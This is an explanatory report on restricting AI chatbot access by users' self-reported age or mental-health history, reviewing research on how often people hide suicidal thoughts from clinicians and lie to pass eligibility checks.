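# Restricting AI access by what users say about themselves: how reliable it is, and the alternatives

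## What a self-report gate is and when people have reason to answer falsely

A self-report gate is a rule that grants, limits or refuses access to a service according to what users say about themselves. The most familiar one online is the date-of-birth box. A chatbot service asks for the user's date of birth at sign-up, then opens either the full product or a restricted version for minors. Nobody checks the date against a document, so a fifteen-year-old who types an early enough year gets the full product.

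The other case is so far only a proposal. In April 2026 a letter to the Guardian suggested that AI platforms screen people before use with two psychiatric tools: the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, and the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a set of questions about suicidal thoughts and acts. Such screening becomes a self-report gate if the platform withholds some or all of its service because of a worrying answer. *Suggested Safety Framework*, a user's post on OpenAI's community forum, proposes a rougher version. Registration would include a question about any history of schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or psychosis, and users who answered yes would get warnings, caps on session length and stronger crisis measures. The post carries no authority, but it describes a complete gate: a question, an attribute (the fact about the user on which the rule depends) and a restriction.

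The case for asking users about psychosis rests on the theory that chatbots can feed delusions. In *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"*, Hudon and Stip (2025) argue that a system that is always available and tends to agree with its user can do this in people already prone to delusions, whereas a therapist would gently test the belief. They offer this as a hypothesis and make no causal claim.

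Ma, Dumaru and colleagues (2026), in *Reconceptualizing Age Assurance as a Sociotechnical Problem*, reviewed 85 publications on checking children's ages and broke such checks into four parts: the evidence, the component that evaluates it, the claim that comes out, and the decision that somebody bases on the claim. The scheme helps to locate the weakness of a self-report gate. An identity document and a typed birth date can both end in the same claim, "over 18", and the claim alone doesn't reveal which of them produced it. The typed version is self-declaration, meaning that the service accepts the stated age without outside evidence. (Ma and colleagues themselves use the word self-attestation for it.)

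### What the two questionnaires measure

*The PHQ-9*, by Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams, presents its questionnaire as a measure of how severe a depression is, which doctors need to know to choose a treatment. The questionnaire has nine items, one for each symptom in the definition of major depression that psychiatrists then used. Patients score each item from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so totals run from 0 to 27. The study's 6,000 participants were patients at primary care and obstetrics-gynaecology clinics.

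Only the ninth item concerns suicide. Respondents rate how often in the past two weeks they have had thoughts of being "better off dead or of hurting yourself in some way". This wording is broad enough to include a passing wish not to be alive and thoughts of self-injury without any wish to die.

*Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) gives some idea of how much people's answers about suicidal thoughts can differ between a screen and a phone call. Adults starting to use Sona, a mental health chatbot, completed the PHQ-9, and a clinician telephoned everyone who scored 1 or more on the ninth item, which asks about thoughts of death or self-harm. In the first phase, 81 of 624 people (13%) scored that high. The clinicians reached 25 of them, and 22 agreed to answer four more questions about recent suicidal thoughts and past attempts.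 Fifteen of the 22 answered no to all four. The ninth item may have picked up something milder than suicidal thinking, or some people may tick a box on a screen and then not repeat it to a stranger on the phone. The study can't separate these explanations.

The Columbia scale is much more specific. *Toward integrating clinical and non-clinical associates of suicidality*, a study of young people in Nairobi, describes the full version. It covers five levels of suicidal ideation (thoughts of ending one's own life), from a wish to be dead up to thoughts with a plan, along with how often the thoughts come, how long they last and how far the person can control them. It also covers suicide attempts, attempts that the person or someone else broke off, and preparations. The Nairobi participants completed it by themselves in about five minutes, so its length is no great obstacle to having people complete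 it before they use a chatbot.

The makers of the Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale had clinical trials in mind, according to Posner and colleagues' 2011 paper of the same name, which reported its first validity results. Researchers also use the scale to decide whom to admit to a study. In *Implementation of brief dialectical behavior therapy skills training*, a Malaysian trial for people with borderline personality disorder, interviewers gave applicants the six-item short form and excluded anyone who had both intent and a plan within the past 24 hours. So the scale has already served as a gate, though a trained interviewer rated the answers.

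### From the clinic to the gate

When a patient answers "yes" to a doctor's question about suicide, the answer mostly leads to help, such as further questions, a change in treatment or another appointment. At a self-report gate, the same answer leads to a restriction. This gives people with the attribute a reason to answer falsely, but the gate works only if they admit to it.

Unlike the result of a blood test, a person's answers to a questionnaire can change with what they hope to gain. A questionnaire's published accuracy, if measured in a clinic, therefore reflects both the questions and the consequences of answering them there, and may not hold where the consequences are different.

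A further difficulty, unrelated to motives, is that the samples behind the Columbia scale's 2011 results were not widely representative. The US National Institute of Mental Health noted this in *Widely Used Screening Tool Shown to Successfully Predict Suicide Attempts* and called for replication in diverse community samples. The general users of a chatbot are very different from the people in any of the 2011 samples. *Initial Validity and Reliability Data on the Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale*, a letter in reply to the 2011 paper, welcomed the results but complained that analysis of the scale had lagged behind its widespread adoption.

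The Sona study put the PHQ-9 inside a real chatbot, but under the conditions of a clinic, so its 13% figure is a poor guide to how many people would say yes on a platform that then shut them out. The app told participants beforehand that a member of the care team would contact them if an answer raised concern, and nobody lost the chatbot by answering yes. Of the 56 people whom clinicians could not reach in the first phase, 48 went on to talk with Sona afterwards. Even the prospect of a telephone call may have had little effect on people's answers, since in follow-up interviews with a handful of participants, several said the call had surprised them, including some who remembered the warning.

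In the study's second phase, a participant texted a clinician about current suicidal thoughts and concrete plans. The clinician asked the county crisis service for a welfare check, but when police visited, the participant denied any suicidal intent. The thoughts may have passed by then, or the participant may have realized what a truthful answer might lead to.

### The incentive to conceal

Concealment means knowingly denying or leaving out an attribute one has, so forgetting doesn't count. Non-disclosure is broader and also includes people who were never asked. What specific reasons do people have to conceal an attribute at a gate?

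Economists' standard way of analyzing this goes back to Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, a sender who knows a fact sends a message about it to a receiver, who then chooses an action. The message is "cheap talk", meaning that sending it carries no penalty in itself and the receiver can't check it. In their example, the fact is a number between 0 and 1. The receiver wants the action to match the number, while the sender wants it to be higher by a fixed amount, *b*. If *b* is above zero, the sender won't consistently report the exact number, because a receiver who believed every report would give the sender a reason to exaggerate. The sender can still be credible with less precise messages. When *b* is 0.05, these can distinguish up to three bands, roughly "low", "middle" and "high". Once *b* reaches 0.25, only one band is left, so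 the message carries no information.

A clinic plausibly falls near the middle of this range. The patient and doctor both want the patient to get better, but the patient may want less intervention than the doctor would choose, and so may admit to low mood but not mention a suicide plan.

A gate is the extreme case, at least if every user wants full access whatever the truth about them. The argument then takes only a few steps:

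1. Suppose the answers do carry information, and the service therefore gives more access to people who say "over 18" than to people who say "under 18".
2. Saying "over 18" is free and the service can't check it, so everyone who wants more access says it, including the fifteen-year-olds.
3. The answer "over 18" now comes from everybody. A user who gives it is as likely to be a minor as a user picked at random.
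4. The service has learned nothing, which contradicts the supposition.

As a prediction about real people this is too strong. Some minors do type their true birth date, and some patients do tell a stranger about the worst week of their lives. The model leaves out that many people dislike lying, that some fear getting caught, and that some want the protections on offer. With those added, a user who has the attribute conceals it when

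*v* − *s* > *c* + *qk*

Here *v* is how much the user values the access they would lose by answering truthfully, and *s* is how much they value the protections that come with the restriction. The user's discomfort at lying is *c*, the chance that the service finds out is *q*, and what the user loses if it does is *k*.

For an unchecked date-of-birth box, *q* is close to zero. So is *k*, if a banned user can open a new account in two minutes. The user then has only a slight guilt about lying to weigh against the appeal of the full product. The forum proposal looks better by this measure than an outright refusal would. An adult who has been through a psychotic episode might welcome a cap on session length, in which case *s* is large, *v* is small, and the person loses little by answering truthfully. If the service refused that person altogether, *v* would be the whole value of the service,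 and the person would get no protection within it to offset the loss.

People differ in how much they mind lying, so some will usually answer truthfully even when doing so has these drawbacks. A "yes" is fairly believable because someone without the attribute gains nothing by claiming it, but a "no" could come from either an honest person or someone concealing the attribute. Theory can't settle how many people conceal it, so that number has to come from measurements of how often people deny things to clinicians and lie to gain access.

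The condition also applies only if users know what their answer will trigger. A first-time user may not know, but one who enters a true birth date, is refused and can go back to the form has learned the rule and may tell friends.

When an attribute grants access instead of blocking it, people have a reason to claim it falsely rather than hide it. In November 2025, advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration discussed a hypothetical AI therapy device for adults with major depression, available first on prescription and then over the counter to people with that diagnosis. Someone who wanted the device but didn't have the diagnosis would have a reason to claim the diagnosis. For the prescription version, the advisers wanted a health care provider to do a comprehensive evaluation first, according to FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025). For the wider uses,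 they thought it would help to include a way to confirm that the patient had a diagnosed depressive disorder.

### Age, crisis history and present suicidal thoughts

The attributes that people propose to gate on differ in whether they stay the same over time, whether any document records them, and whether users know they have them. These differences affect what a designer can do about false answers.

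Age is the simplest thing for a self-report gate to ask about. A date of birth never changes and nearly everyone knows their own, so a false answer is almost always deliberate. Governments also record dates of birth, so a service could in principle check the answer.

Crisis history, meaning past suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts, psychosis or psychiatric hospitalisation, is messier. Past events stay fixed, but new ones can be added. A hospital stay leaves a medical record, though a chatbot company would not normally have it, and suicidal thoughts that a person never mentioned to anyone leave no record. Most people will remember such things, but psychosis is a partial exception. James MacCabe, who studies psychosis at King's College London, told Hart (2025), in *Chatbots Can Trigger a Mental Health Crisis*, that people who develop delusions "don't realize they're delusions". Someone in that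 position who answers no believes the answer, so rewarding honesty would not change it. In the same article, the psychiatrist John Torous said that people may not know they have this kind of risk. A gate on crisis history also cannot identify people who have not yet had their first episode.

People know whether they are having suicidal thoughts, but the thoughts come and go, and no document records them. The Sona study shows how quickly a sign-up answer becomes outdated. At the start of its second phase, 133 of the 650 participants screened positive by scoring 1 or more on the ninth item. Of the 83 who answered it again after 30 days, 45 scored zero. The other 50 who had screened positive did not complete the follow-up, so the true proportion is uncertain. By the end of the month, another 39 participants had triggered their first alert, bringing the total to 172. A gate based only on the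 sign-up answer would have kept restricting many people whose thoughts had passed, and would have let in the 39 whose first alert came later.

*The Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale* offers some support for asking about the past rather than the present. Among adolescents, suicidal ideation with intent at the worst point of their lives was associated with four times the risk of a later attempt that current ideation was. But those adolescents were answering researchers, and a user facing a gate can very easily deny an old crisis that nobody else knows about.

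### Four measures of accuracy

Comparing gates requires a few terms, and an example with 1,000 users is the quickest way to get them. Suppose a platform gives everyone the PHQ-9 and restricts those who score 10 or more. In the questionnaire's first validation study that cut-off had a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 88% for major depression, figures that *Sex Difference in the Association between High-sensitivity C-reactive Protein and Depression* quotes in a study of Korean survey data. (The Korean version, with the same cut-off, came out at 81.8% and 89.9%, so the numbers shift somewhat between versions and populations even when nobody has a special reason to lie.)

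Prevalence is the share of all users who have the attribute. If it is 10%, 100 of the 1,000 users are depressed. Sensitivity is the share of people with the attribute whom the test identifies, here 88 of the 100. Specificity is the share of people without the attribute whom the test clears, here 792 of the other 900. The platform restricts the remaining 108 by mistake. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the attribute. The platform flags 196 people, and 88 of them, or 45%, are depressed.

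The positive predictive value depends heavily on prevalence. If only 10 of the 1,000 users were depressed, the same questionnaire would flag about 9 of them along with 119 who were not, and the positive predictive value would fall to 7%.

If users find out what the score is for, everyone who would have scored 10 or more has the same reason to understate their symptoms, whether or not a psychiatrist would diagnose them. Suppose half of them do so (an invented figure, to show the arithmetic).

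| | Truthful answers | Half of high scorers conceal |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed, restricted | 88 | 44 |
| Depressed, admitted | 12 | 56 |
| Not depressed, restricted | 108 | 54 |
| Not depressed, admitted | 792 | 846 |
| Sensitivity | 88% | 44% |
| Specificity | 88% | 94% |
| Positive predictive value | 45% | 45% |

Sensitivity has halved, and the number of depressed people who get through without any restriction has risen from 12 to 56. Yet the positive predictive value is unchanged, and specificity has improved. A platform that followed up only the people it had flagged would still find that 45% of them were depressed, so it would see no sign of a problem. To detect the change, it would have to assess a sample of the users it had let in, under conditions where they had no reason to keep concealing their depression.

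## How often patients hide suicidal thoughts from clinicians

To measure how often patients hide suicidal thoughts, researchers need evidence other than what the patients told their clinicians. No document records these thoughts, so researchers usually find people who have admitted them elsewhere and check what those people told a clinician. Other researchers start from a suicide attempt or a death and search the medical records for the patient's last answer about suicidal thoughts. These methods capture different people and different kinds of concealment, which helps explain why the published rates disagree.

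Obegi (2021), in *How Common is Recent Denial of Suicidal Ideation*, reviewed 22 papers published since 2000. About half of people with suicidal thoughts denied them in interviews. About half of those who died by suicide, and about 30% of those who attempted it, had denied such thoughts in the week or month before. This was a narrative review, so "about half" summarizes the literature and has no margin of error. The first figure is the closest to a rate of concealment, because there was separate evidence that the thoughts existed. The other two are less direct, because someone who attempted suicide three weeks after denying such thoughts may have been telling the truth at the time.

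Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* (2021) gives an example from the review in which nearly 60% of people who reported suicidal thoughts in an app denied them in a telephone interview less than 24 hours later. The telephone calls to Sona's users showed a similar gap. Some people's thoughts will have passed overnight, but Obegi told the magazine that "the problem is us" when patients admit something on paper and deny it in person.

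*Concealment of Suicidal Ideation in Psychotherapy* (Blanchard, 2017) cites a study in which 13.8% of 355 clients at a college counselling centre denied suicidal thoughts on the intake questionnaire, then admitted them when a counsellor did a full assessment. Many of the 355 presumably had no suicidal thoughts to hide, so the rate among those who had them must have been higher.

A more direct approach is to ask people whether they have ever hidden suicidal thoughts. Levy, Scherer and colleagues (2019) did this in *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats*, using two online surveys with a total of 4,510 US adults. Among respondents who had experienced suicidal thoughts, 38% in one survey and 37% in the other had at some time avoided telling a clinician. The agreement is encouraging because the samples differed widely in age, with averages of 36 and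 61. But "avoided telling" includes people who kept quiet because nobody asked, and the question covered a lifetime of appointments, so the figures also include people who hid the thoughts at first and told a clinician later.

Blanchard reports a survey that asked more bluntly, in which 31% of 547 therapy clients said they had lied to their therapist about suicidal thoughts. The 547 again include clients who never had such thoughts. All these surveys also miss people who are still unwilling to admit the thoughts to anyone, including researchers.

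### Telling anyone at all

Hallford, Rusanov and colleagues pooled 94 studies with 1,044,629 participants in *Disclosure of suicidal ideation and behaviours* (2023). They estimated that 45.9% of people with suicidal thoughts or behaviour had told anyone, whether a doctor, a friend or a relative.

The 95% confidence interval for that average, 41.9% to 49.9%, shows how precisely the studies estimate it. The prediction interval, 12.3% to 81.8%, is the range forecast for a new study with different people in a different place. "Fewer than half of people tell anyone" is therefore a fair summary of past research, but it's close to useless as a prediction for a particular group. If a company used 45.9% to plan for its own users, the actual share who had told someone might be as low as one in eight or as high as four in five.

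When Hallford and colleagues removed outliers, the average hardly changed and the prediction interval narrowed to between 35.8% and 55.7%. But this left only 33 of the 94 studies. Discarding so many results for being far from the rest will make the remainder agree more closely, so the original, wider interval is safer for planning.

Women and people with psychiatric disorders disclosed more often, while people who had died by suicide had disclosed less often than people in community samples. Disclosure was also higher when the thoughts or behaviour covered a longer period, perhaps because people had had more time to tell someone. For thoughts within the past month, the relevant period for a gate that asks about present thoughts, the estimate was only 38%, according to one of the researchers in Healthed's *Most people thinking about suicide don’t tell anyone*.

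None of these figures strictly measures how often patients hide suicidal thoughts from clinicians. A man who tells his wife about such thoughts but denies them to his doctor counts as having disclosed them, and a woman who told nobody because nobody asked counts as not having disclosed them.

Results for adolescents vary just as widely. For *Characterizing Silence* (2025), Spears, Shin and Cha used Instagram to recruit 13- to 17-year-olds with a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour. The survey was anonymous and didn't require a parent's consent, since teenagers who hide suicidal thoughts from a parent are unlikely to ask that parent for consent. Of the 154 in the final sample, 28% had told no family member or peer. The researchers had excluded 30 others who had told everyone in their lives, and including them lowers the figure to about 23%. Those who had told nobody tended to have suicidal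 thoughts more often than the rest.

Spears and colleagues cite one study in which 39% of young people with a mental health provider had never told that provider about their suicidal thoughts. In another study, between 17% and 36% of adolescents who had been in treatment had kept self-injury, suicidal thoughts or attempts from their providers.

*Characteristics of Disclosure of Suicidal and Nonsuicidal Behaviors* (Brausch, Kalgren and Howd, 2024) found much more openness among 100 adolescent inpatients: 75% had told someone about suicidal thoughts and 84% about a suicide attempt. Some were probably in hospital because they had told someone, so the sample likely overstates how open adolescents are in general.

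### Why a missed case is not necessarily a lie

Studies that start from deaths produce the most alarming numbers, and these are easy to misread. McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues (2019), in *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide*, combined 71 studies that recorded whether people had expressed suicidal thoughts and whether they later died by suicide. The studies covered 4,669,303 people, of whom 5,811 died by suicide. (Two huge studies account for over 90% of the people, and the median study had only 235. The main result held without the two.)

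McHugh and colleagues treated the expression of suicidal thoughts as a test for later suicide and calculated its accuracy. "Other settings" in the table means primary care, the general population, the military and prisons.

| | All studies | Psychiatric patients | Other settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of studies | 71 | 58 | 13 |
| Sensitivity | 41% | 46% | 22% |
| Specificity | 86% | 81% | 96% |
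| Positive predictive value | 1.7% | 3.9% | 0.3% |

The positive predictive values come from the 29 studies that followed people over time, for an average of 9.1 years. Out of 1,000 people who expressed suicidal thoughts, about 17 died by suicide during follow-up. Outside psychiatric settings, the figure was about three in 1,000. So even a truthful yes is a poor predictor of suicide, although it is a good indication that the person is in distress.

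Sensitivity, the share of suicides in which the person had expressed suicidal thoughts, ranged from 0% to 97% across the studies. Much of that variation depended on how many people in a study expressed suicidal thoughts. When more people do, that group will include more of those who later die by suicide and more of those who don't. Formal questionnaires and structured interviews predicted suicide no better than clinicians' own ways of identifying suicidal thoughts. People with suicidal plans had 8.5 times the odds of suicide, a stronger association than for thoughts alone, though only four studies measured this.

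Of every 100 people who died by suicide, then, 59 had not expressed suicidal thoughts at the earlier assessment. How many of the 59 were concealing them? If we ignore people who say yes without having the thoughts, sensitivity is the product of two shares:

sensitivity = *a* × *d*

Here *a* is the share of those who later died who had suicidal thoughts at the time of the assessment, and *d* is the share of that group who disclosed them. If everyone with suicidal thoughts disclosed them, *d* is 100% and *a* is 41%. If only half did, as in Obegi's review, *a* is 82%, and for every 100 people who died, 41 of the 59 who reported no suicidal thoughts were concealing them. The data on deaths give only the product of *a* and *d*, so they are consistent with both possibilities.

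*a* is probably well below 100%. Suicidal thoughts can come and go, so a question asked on a good day can miss them. They can also begin later in the nine years. For example, a person who is well at the start might become suicidal after losing a marriage and a job in the sixth year. McHugh and colleagues think that people who died by suicide without having expressed suicidal thoughts earlier probably developed them closer to their deaths.

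Clinicians sometimes don't ask patients about suicidal thoughts. *Documentation of suicidality in connection with specialised healthcare for physical conditions*, a Swedish review of the records of people who died by suicide, found suicidal thoughts or behaviour mentioned in only 24% of cases over the last two years of life. Roughly a third of the patients had been in contact with a hospital or specialist doctor about a physical condition in their last month, but most of those had no suicide risk assessment. It would be wrong to describe these patients' non-disclosure as concealment.

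When a patient dies soon after denying suicidal thoughts, it is less likely that the thoughts developed after the denial. In *Risk factors proximate to suicide and suicide risk assessment*, Berman examined the records of 157 patients who died by suicide. Two-thirds had denied suicidal thoughts when a clinician last asked, and half of those patients died within two days. The patients who denied suicidal thoughts had much the same recorded symptoms, behaviour and circumstances as those who had reported them.

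It seems unlikely that most of the patients who died within two days had no suicidal thoughts when they answered. But the sample includes only people who died, so it doesn't show how many others denied such thoughts over the same period and came to no harm.

### Asking patients why they said no

The only way to learn whether a particular patient hid suicidal thoughts or had none is to ask the patient, which is possible if the patient survives. In *Understanding Why Patients May Not Report Suicidal Ideation*, Richards and colleagues (2019) searched the Washington State records of Kaiser Permanente, a health care company, for adults who had answered "not at all" to the PHQ-9's ninth item and attempted suicide within the next 60 days. They found 42, and 26 of them agreed to an interview.

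Many said they had not been having suicidal thoughts when they filled in the questionnaire. Several described unplanned attempts after heavy drinking, and about a third of the 26 had drunk alcohol at the time of the attempt. Asking patients at a clinic two weeks earlier could not have revealed intentions they had not yet formed.

Others had a problem with the question itself. Some answered the ninth item based on how they felt in the doctor's office, where they were "just trying to get better", rather than how they had felt over the past two weeks. A man with earlier suicide attempts said he had never felt suicidal for days before them, but would have said yes if asked whether he was emotionally overwhelmed. These people gave inaccurate or incomplete answers without meaning to hide anything.

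The rest had suicidal thoughts and chose not to report them, most often because they feared what would follow. One participant disliked the close watching that came with an admission, and added, "I don't want my privileges taken away or anything." Restricting AI access based on what users say about themselves also means taking privileges away from people because of what they disclose.

Richards and colleagues describe themes without counting cases, so we don't know how the 26 divided between these groups. The interviews also depend on memory. Half took place more than a month after the attempt, one of them more than a year after, and some participants had to be reminded what they had answered. The 16 people who refused or could not be reached may have included more of those determined to hide their suicidal thoughts.

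Even so, the interviews show that not everyone who denied suicidal thoughts was hiding them. Better incentives or more reassurance could encourage people to disclose thoughts they were hiding, and clearer wording could help those who misunderstood the question. None of these changes would have identified people who were not suicidal when they answered.

### Asking everyone

Much of the evidence so far comes from people in mental health care, whereas every new user would have to answer a gate's question. The closest medical equivalent is universal screening, in which hospital staff ask every patient about suicide, including those who came in with a broken arm. Several large studies from 2025 and 2026 report how this works in practice.

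They mostly use the Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ), which has three yes-or-no questions about recent thoughts of death or suicide and one about ever having attempted suicide. In the study that introduced it for young emergency patients, the ASQ had a sensitivity of 97% when compared with a more extensive assessment. But a patient determined to conceal suicidal thoughts can deny them on both.

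The results are far worse when screening is checked against later suicide attempts. *Screening and Risk Algorithms for Detecting Pediatric Suicide Risk* (Aseltine, Sacco and colleagues, 2025) followed 19,653 patients aged 10 to 18 who visited a children's emergency department in the northeastern United States. Staff asked them the ASQ questions aloud and used a short form of the Columbia scale to grade those whose answers raised concern but no immediate alarm. During follow-up, which lasted between six months and two and a half years, 495 of the patients were treated for a suicide attempt. Of these, 181 (37%) had screened as moderate or high risk, 302 as low or minimal risk, and 12 had not completed the screening. Among all the patients flagged as moderate or high risk, 11% went on to attempt suicide.

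Some of the 302 missed cases had disclosed something but fell below the hospital's cut-off. Patients in the "low risk" group had answered yes to something on the ASQ, but their answers on the Columbia scale then placed them below the threshold for action. *Feasibility and importance of universal suicide screening in a pediatric emergency department*, which covers the same age group over the same two years and also counts 17,332 screened patients, puts 7% of them in this group. When they came back to the emergency department within six months, they were about seven times as likely as minimal-risk patients to have attempted suicide. A platform that restricts only its highest scorers would make the same kind of error, even if its users answered honestly.

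Goklish, Haroz and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Machine Learning Models and Screening to Enhance Suicide Risk Identification*, used a much shorter window of 90 days. They studied 7,897 adults, nearly all of them American Indian, at one emergency department in the US southwest. Within 90 days of a visit, 55 patients attempted suicide or died by it. Of these, 41, including everyone who died, had not screened positive at any visit in the 90 days before. Counted by visit, the screen's sensitivity was 18%.

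Nobody had validated the ASQ among American Indian patients, and 55 is a small number, so the exact percentage deserves little weight. But a long follow-up, which explains much of McHugh and colleagues' result, can't explain this one.

Universal screening also identifies surprisingly few people. Cotter, Noor and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Suicide Screening in the Hospital Setting*, analysed 76,924 screenings from the first year of a programme at a medical centre in the southeastern United States. Among adults aged 25 and over, only 2.4% answered yes to any of the ASQ's questions, one of which covers attempts at any time in their lives. By comparison, 5.3% of US adults reported suicidal thoughts in a national survey the paper cites. The populations differ and the two sets of questions may cover different periods, so the gap is only weak evidence that many patients who would report suicidal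 thoughts in a survey deny them to a nurse at admission.

### What patients are afraid of

The most detailed evidence on why patients hide suicidal thoughts comes from Blanchard and Farber's *It is never okay to talk about suicide* (2020), which covers 66 therapy clients who admitted doing so. The clients explained in their own words why they had hidden the thoughts and what the therapist could have done differently. Seventy percent gave a practical consequence outside therapy as the reason, mainly involuntary hospitalisation, which they expected even if they disclosed only mild suicidal thoughts. Shame and embarrassment mattered too, but less. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if the therapist reduced or controlled the threat of hospitalisation.

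Blanchard's dissertation, which analysed 107 concealers and probably shares some of the same participants, reports that clients also had practical fears about unwanted medication, family or employers finding out, and the effect on their studies or career. In a subsample of 64 who wrote about what would help, 32 asked for some assurance about when a therapist has to report what a client says. Most of the concealers thought hiding their suicidal thoughts had no effect on their therapy, so they had little reason to disclose them.

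In other surveys, stigma was the most common reason. Levy and colleagues' respondents most often chose embarrassment, at just over 70% in both samples, followed by not wanting to be judged or lectured. Between half and two-thirds also chose not wanting to do something difficult afterwards, such as taking medication, and slightly over half did not want the information in their medical record. These percentages combine suicidal thoughts with depression, abuse and sexual assault. Stigma also ranked first in *Are you having thoughts of suicide?*, a survey of 306 undergraduates who had experienced suicidal thoughts.

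The findings may differ partly because Levy and colleagues' respondents could tick as many reasons as they liked from a list, while Blanchard and Farber's wrote their own. They may also differ because of who was asking. Unlike a friend, a therapist can start an involuntary admission, so clients have more reason to think about being hospitalized when they talk to a therapist.

The adolescents in Spears and colleagues' study explained why they had kept their suicidal thoughts from a relative, friend or partner they were otherwise close to. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated wanting to cope alone at 2.6 and fear of a bad reaction at 2.4, but resistance to intervention at only 1.5.

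Adolescents worry about what will happen if they confide in a professional, especially that their parents will be told. Participants in *Navigating self-injury in a digital world*, an interview study of young people who self-injure, said that a therapist's duty to inform parents made it hard to seek help. One had never looked for help because they assumed nothing suitable existed. A simple model of an access gate, in which people either answer truthfully or lie, leaves out this response. People who dislike both options can stay away, and studies of disclosure then don't count them.

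A few of the motives for hiding suicidal thoughts have little to do with consequences for the patient. One of Richards and colleagues' interviewees wanted her providers to feel they were helping, even if they weren't. Another expected providers to do nothing because of her drinking. Several did not want to worry other people. An anonymous form or a promise of confidentiality may do little to encourage disclosure by someone who thinks it is pointless.

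Blanchard and Farber suggest that therapists explain clearly what does and does not lead to hospitalisation, because clients may have exaggerated ideas about it. This is good advice in a clinic, since a client who learns that passing thoughts of suicide rarely lead to hospitalisation has less reason to hide them.

The clear explanation that helps in a clinic could backfire at an access gate, because users who read it would learn that they will definitely lose access if they answer yes. Such an explanation encourages honest answers only where the real consequence is milder than the one people imagine, as it might be if the platform only showed an extra page of crisis contacts.

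### Denying a past crisis

A patient who reports a past suicide attempt in one interview and later denies ever having made one has answered wrongly at least once. Suicidal thoughts can change between interviews, so repeated questions about past attempts are a better test of whether patients answer accurately than any test based on current thoughts. They are also the closest clinical counterpart to restricting AI access by asking users about their crisis history.

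*Pediatric Suicide Attempt Non-Disclosure* (Ros, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) used records from a Chicago children's hospital that screens every patient aged 10 and over for suicide risk. Between late 2019 and late 2023, staff re-screened 339 young people who had earlier said that they had tried to kill themselves. At 140 of the roughly 500 later visits (28%), the patient denied ever having done so.

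In 26 of the 140 cases, the records showed that the original yes was wrong and the later denial was true, for instance because the patient had planned an attempt but not made one, or because someone had entered the wrong answer. Without those cases, the rate is about 24%. That could still be too high, because staff never followed up the original yes in some of the remaining cases and so could not have caught a mistake. It could also understate concealment in general, because young people who hid an attempt at every visit never entered the sample.

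In 74 cases, the hospital did no suicide assessment after the patient said no. Patients had come about a physical complaint at 93% of these visits, compared with 62% of the earlier visits at which the same group had said yes. Ros and colleagues suggest that some patients said no because they wanted to avoid another psychiatric assessment. But in nearly half of the 74 cases, the first yes had led to no assessment, so those patients may instead have learned that telling the truth achieved nothing. In the survey of 547 adult therapy clients that Blanchard reports, 10% said they had lied to their therapist about a past suicide attempt.

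People with the most serious psychiatric histories may be the least willing to disclose suicide risk. *Past Levels of Mental Health Intervention and Current Nondisclosure of Suicide Risk* (Podlogar, Gutierrez and Joiner, 2022) reported on 282 men over 50. Those who had been in a psychiatric hospital were more likely to withhold their current suicide risk on a screening questionnaire, while those who had received only outpatient therapy for suicidal thoughts or behaviour were more likely to report it in full.

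The study couldn't establish cause, though the obvious explanation is that the first group learned in hospital what disclosure can lead to. The severity of the men's suicidal thoughts and their shame about mental illness accounted for part of the link. The researchers also chose this group after the fact, because their samples of military personnel and of LGBTQ young adults were too small for the analysis.

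These men may not have been lying. *Allowing for Nondisclosure in High Suicide Risk Groups* (Podlogar and Joiner, 2020) uses the term "explicit nondisclosure" for choosing an option such as "prefer not to disclose". A hospital can treat that choice as a warning, and under the ASQ's instructions a refusal to answer counts as a positive result. If an AI access check did the same, users who refused to answer would be restricted just like those who said yes, and they would soon learn to say no. If it let people through when they declined to answer, anyone could avoid the restriction without lying.

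This evidence suggests that a question about crisis history may miss the people a designer would most want it to find, those who have been in a psychiatric hospital. They remember most clearly what they lost by answering honestly before, and they appear to be the most reluctant to do so again.

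## How often people answer falsely when the answer decides access

Patients who admit to suicidal thoughts may get unwanted attention, but clinics seldom turn them away for it. Researchers studying what people do when the truth would exclude them have looked instead at paid studies, the medical examinations pilots must pass, and social media platforms with a minimum age.

### A paid survey with an eligibility rule

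The cleanest evidence concerns flu vaccination, which few people have strong reasons to hide. In *Association Between Financial Incentives and Participant Deception About Study Eligibility*, Fernandez Lynch, Joffe and colleagues (2019) invited a random sample of an American survey company's panel to fill in a one-minute online questionnaire about vaccines. The invitation stated the payment, but people saw the eligibility rule only after clicking the link. In all, 2,275 adults responded, 325 in each of seven randomly assigned groups.

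In the control group, anyone who had ever received any vaccine qualified for $5, and all but five people said they had. The survey then asked whether they had received a flu vaccine in the past six months. Their payment didn't depend on the answer, so they had no reason to lie, and 52.2% said yes.

The other six groups got the same flu question, but their answer decided whether they could take part. Three groups were told that they qualified only if they had recently received a flu vaccine, and three that they qualified only if they had not. The payment was $5, $10 or $20, and anyone who gave the disqualifying answer got nothing.

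Since chance alone decided who went into which group, the true vaccination rate should have been about the same in all of them. The reported rate was not:

| Payment | Vaccine required: said they had it | Ineligible people who lied (estimate) | Vaccine disqualifying: said they had it | Ineligible people who lied (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 63.1% | 22.8% | 46.5% | 10.9% |
| $10 | 62.8% | 22.2% | 41.8% | 19.9% |
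| $20 | 62.1% | 20.7% | 46.7% | 10.5% |

Nobody looked at a vaccination record, so the estimates of lying come entirely from comparing groups. Take the people who needed a flu vaccine to earn $5. Judging by the control group, 47.8% of them had not had one and were therefore ineligible. Yet 63.1% claimed to have had one, 10.9 percentage points more than in the control group. The extra claims must have come from the ineligible 47.8%, so the share of ineligible people who lied was

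(63.1 − 52.2) / 47.8 = 22.8%

When being vaccinated disqualified people, the 52.2% who had received the vaccine were ineligible, so the calculation for $5 is (52.2 − 46.5) / 52.2 = 10.9%.

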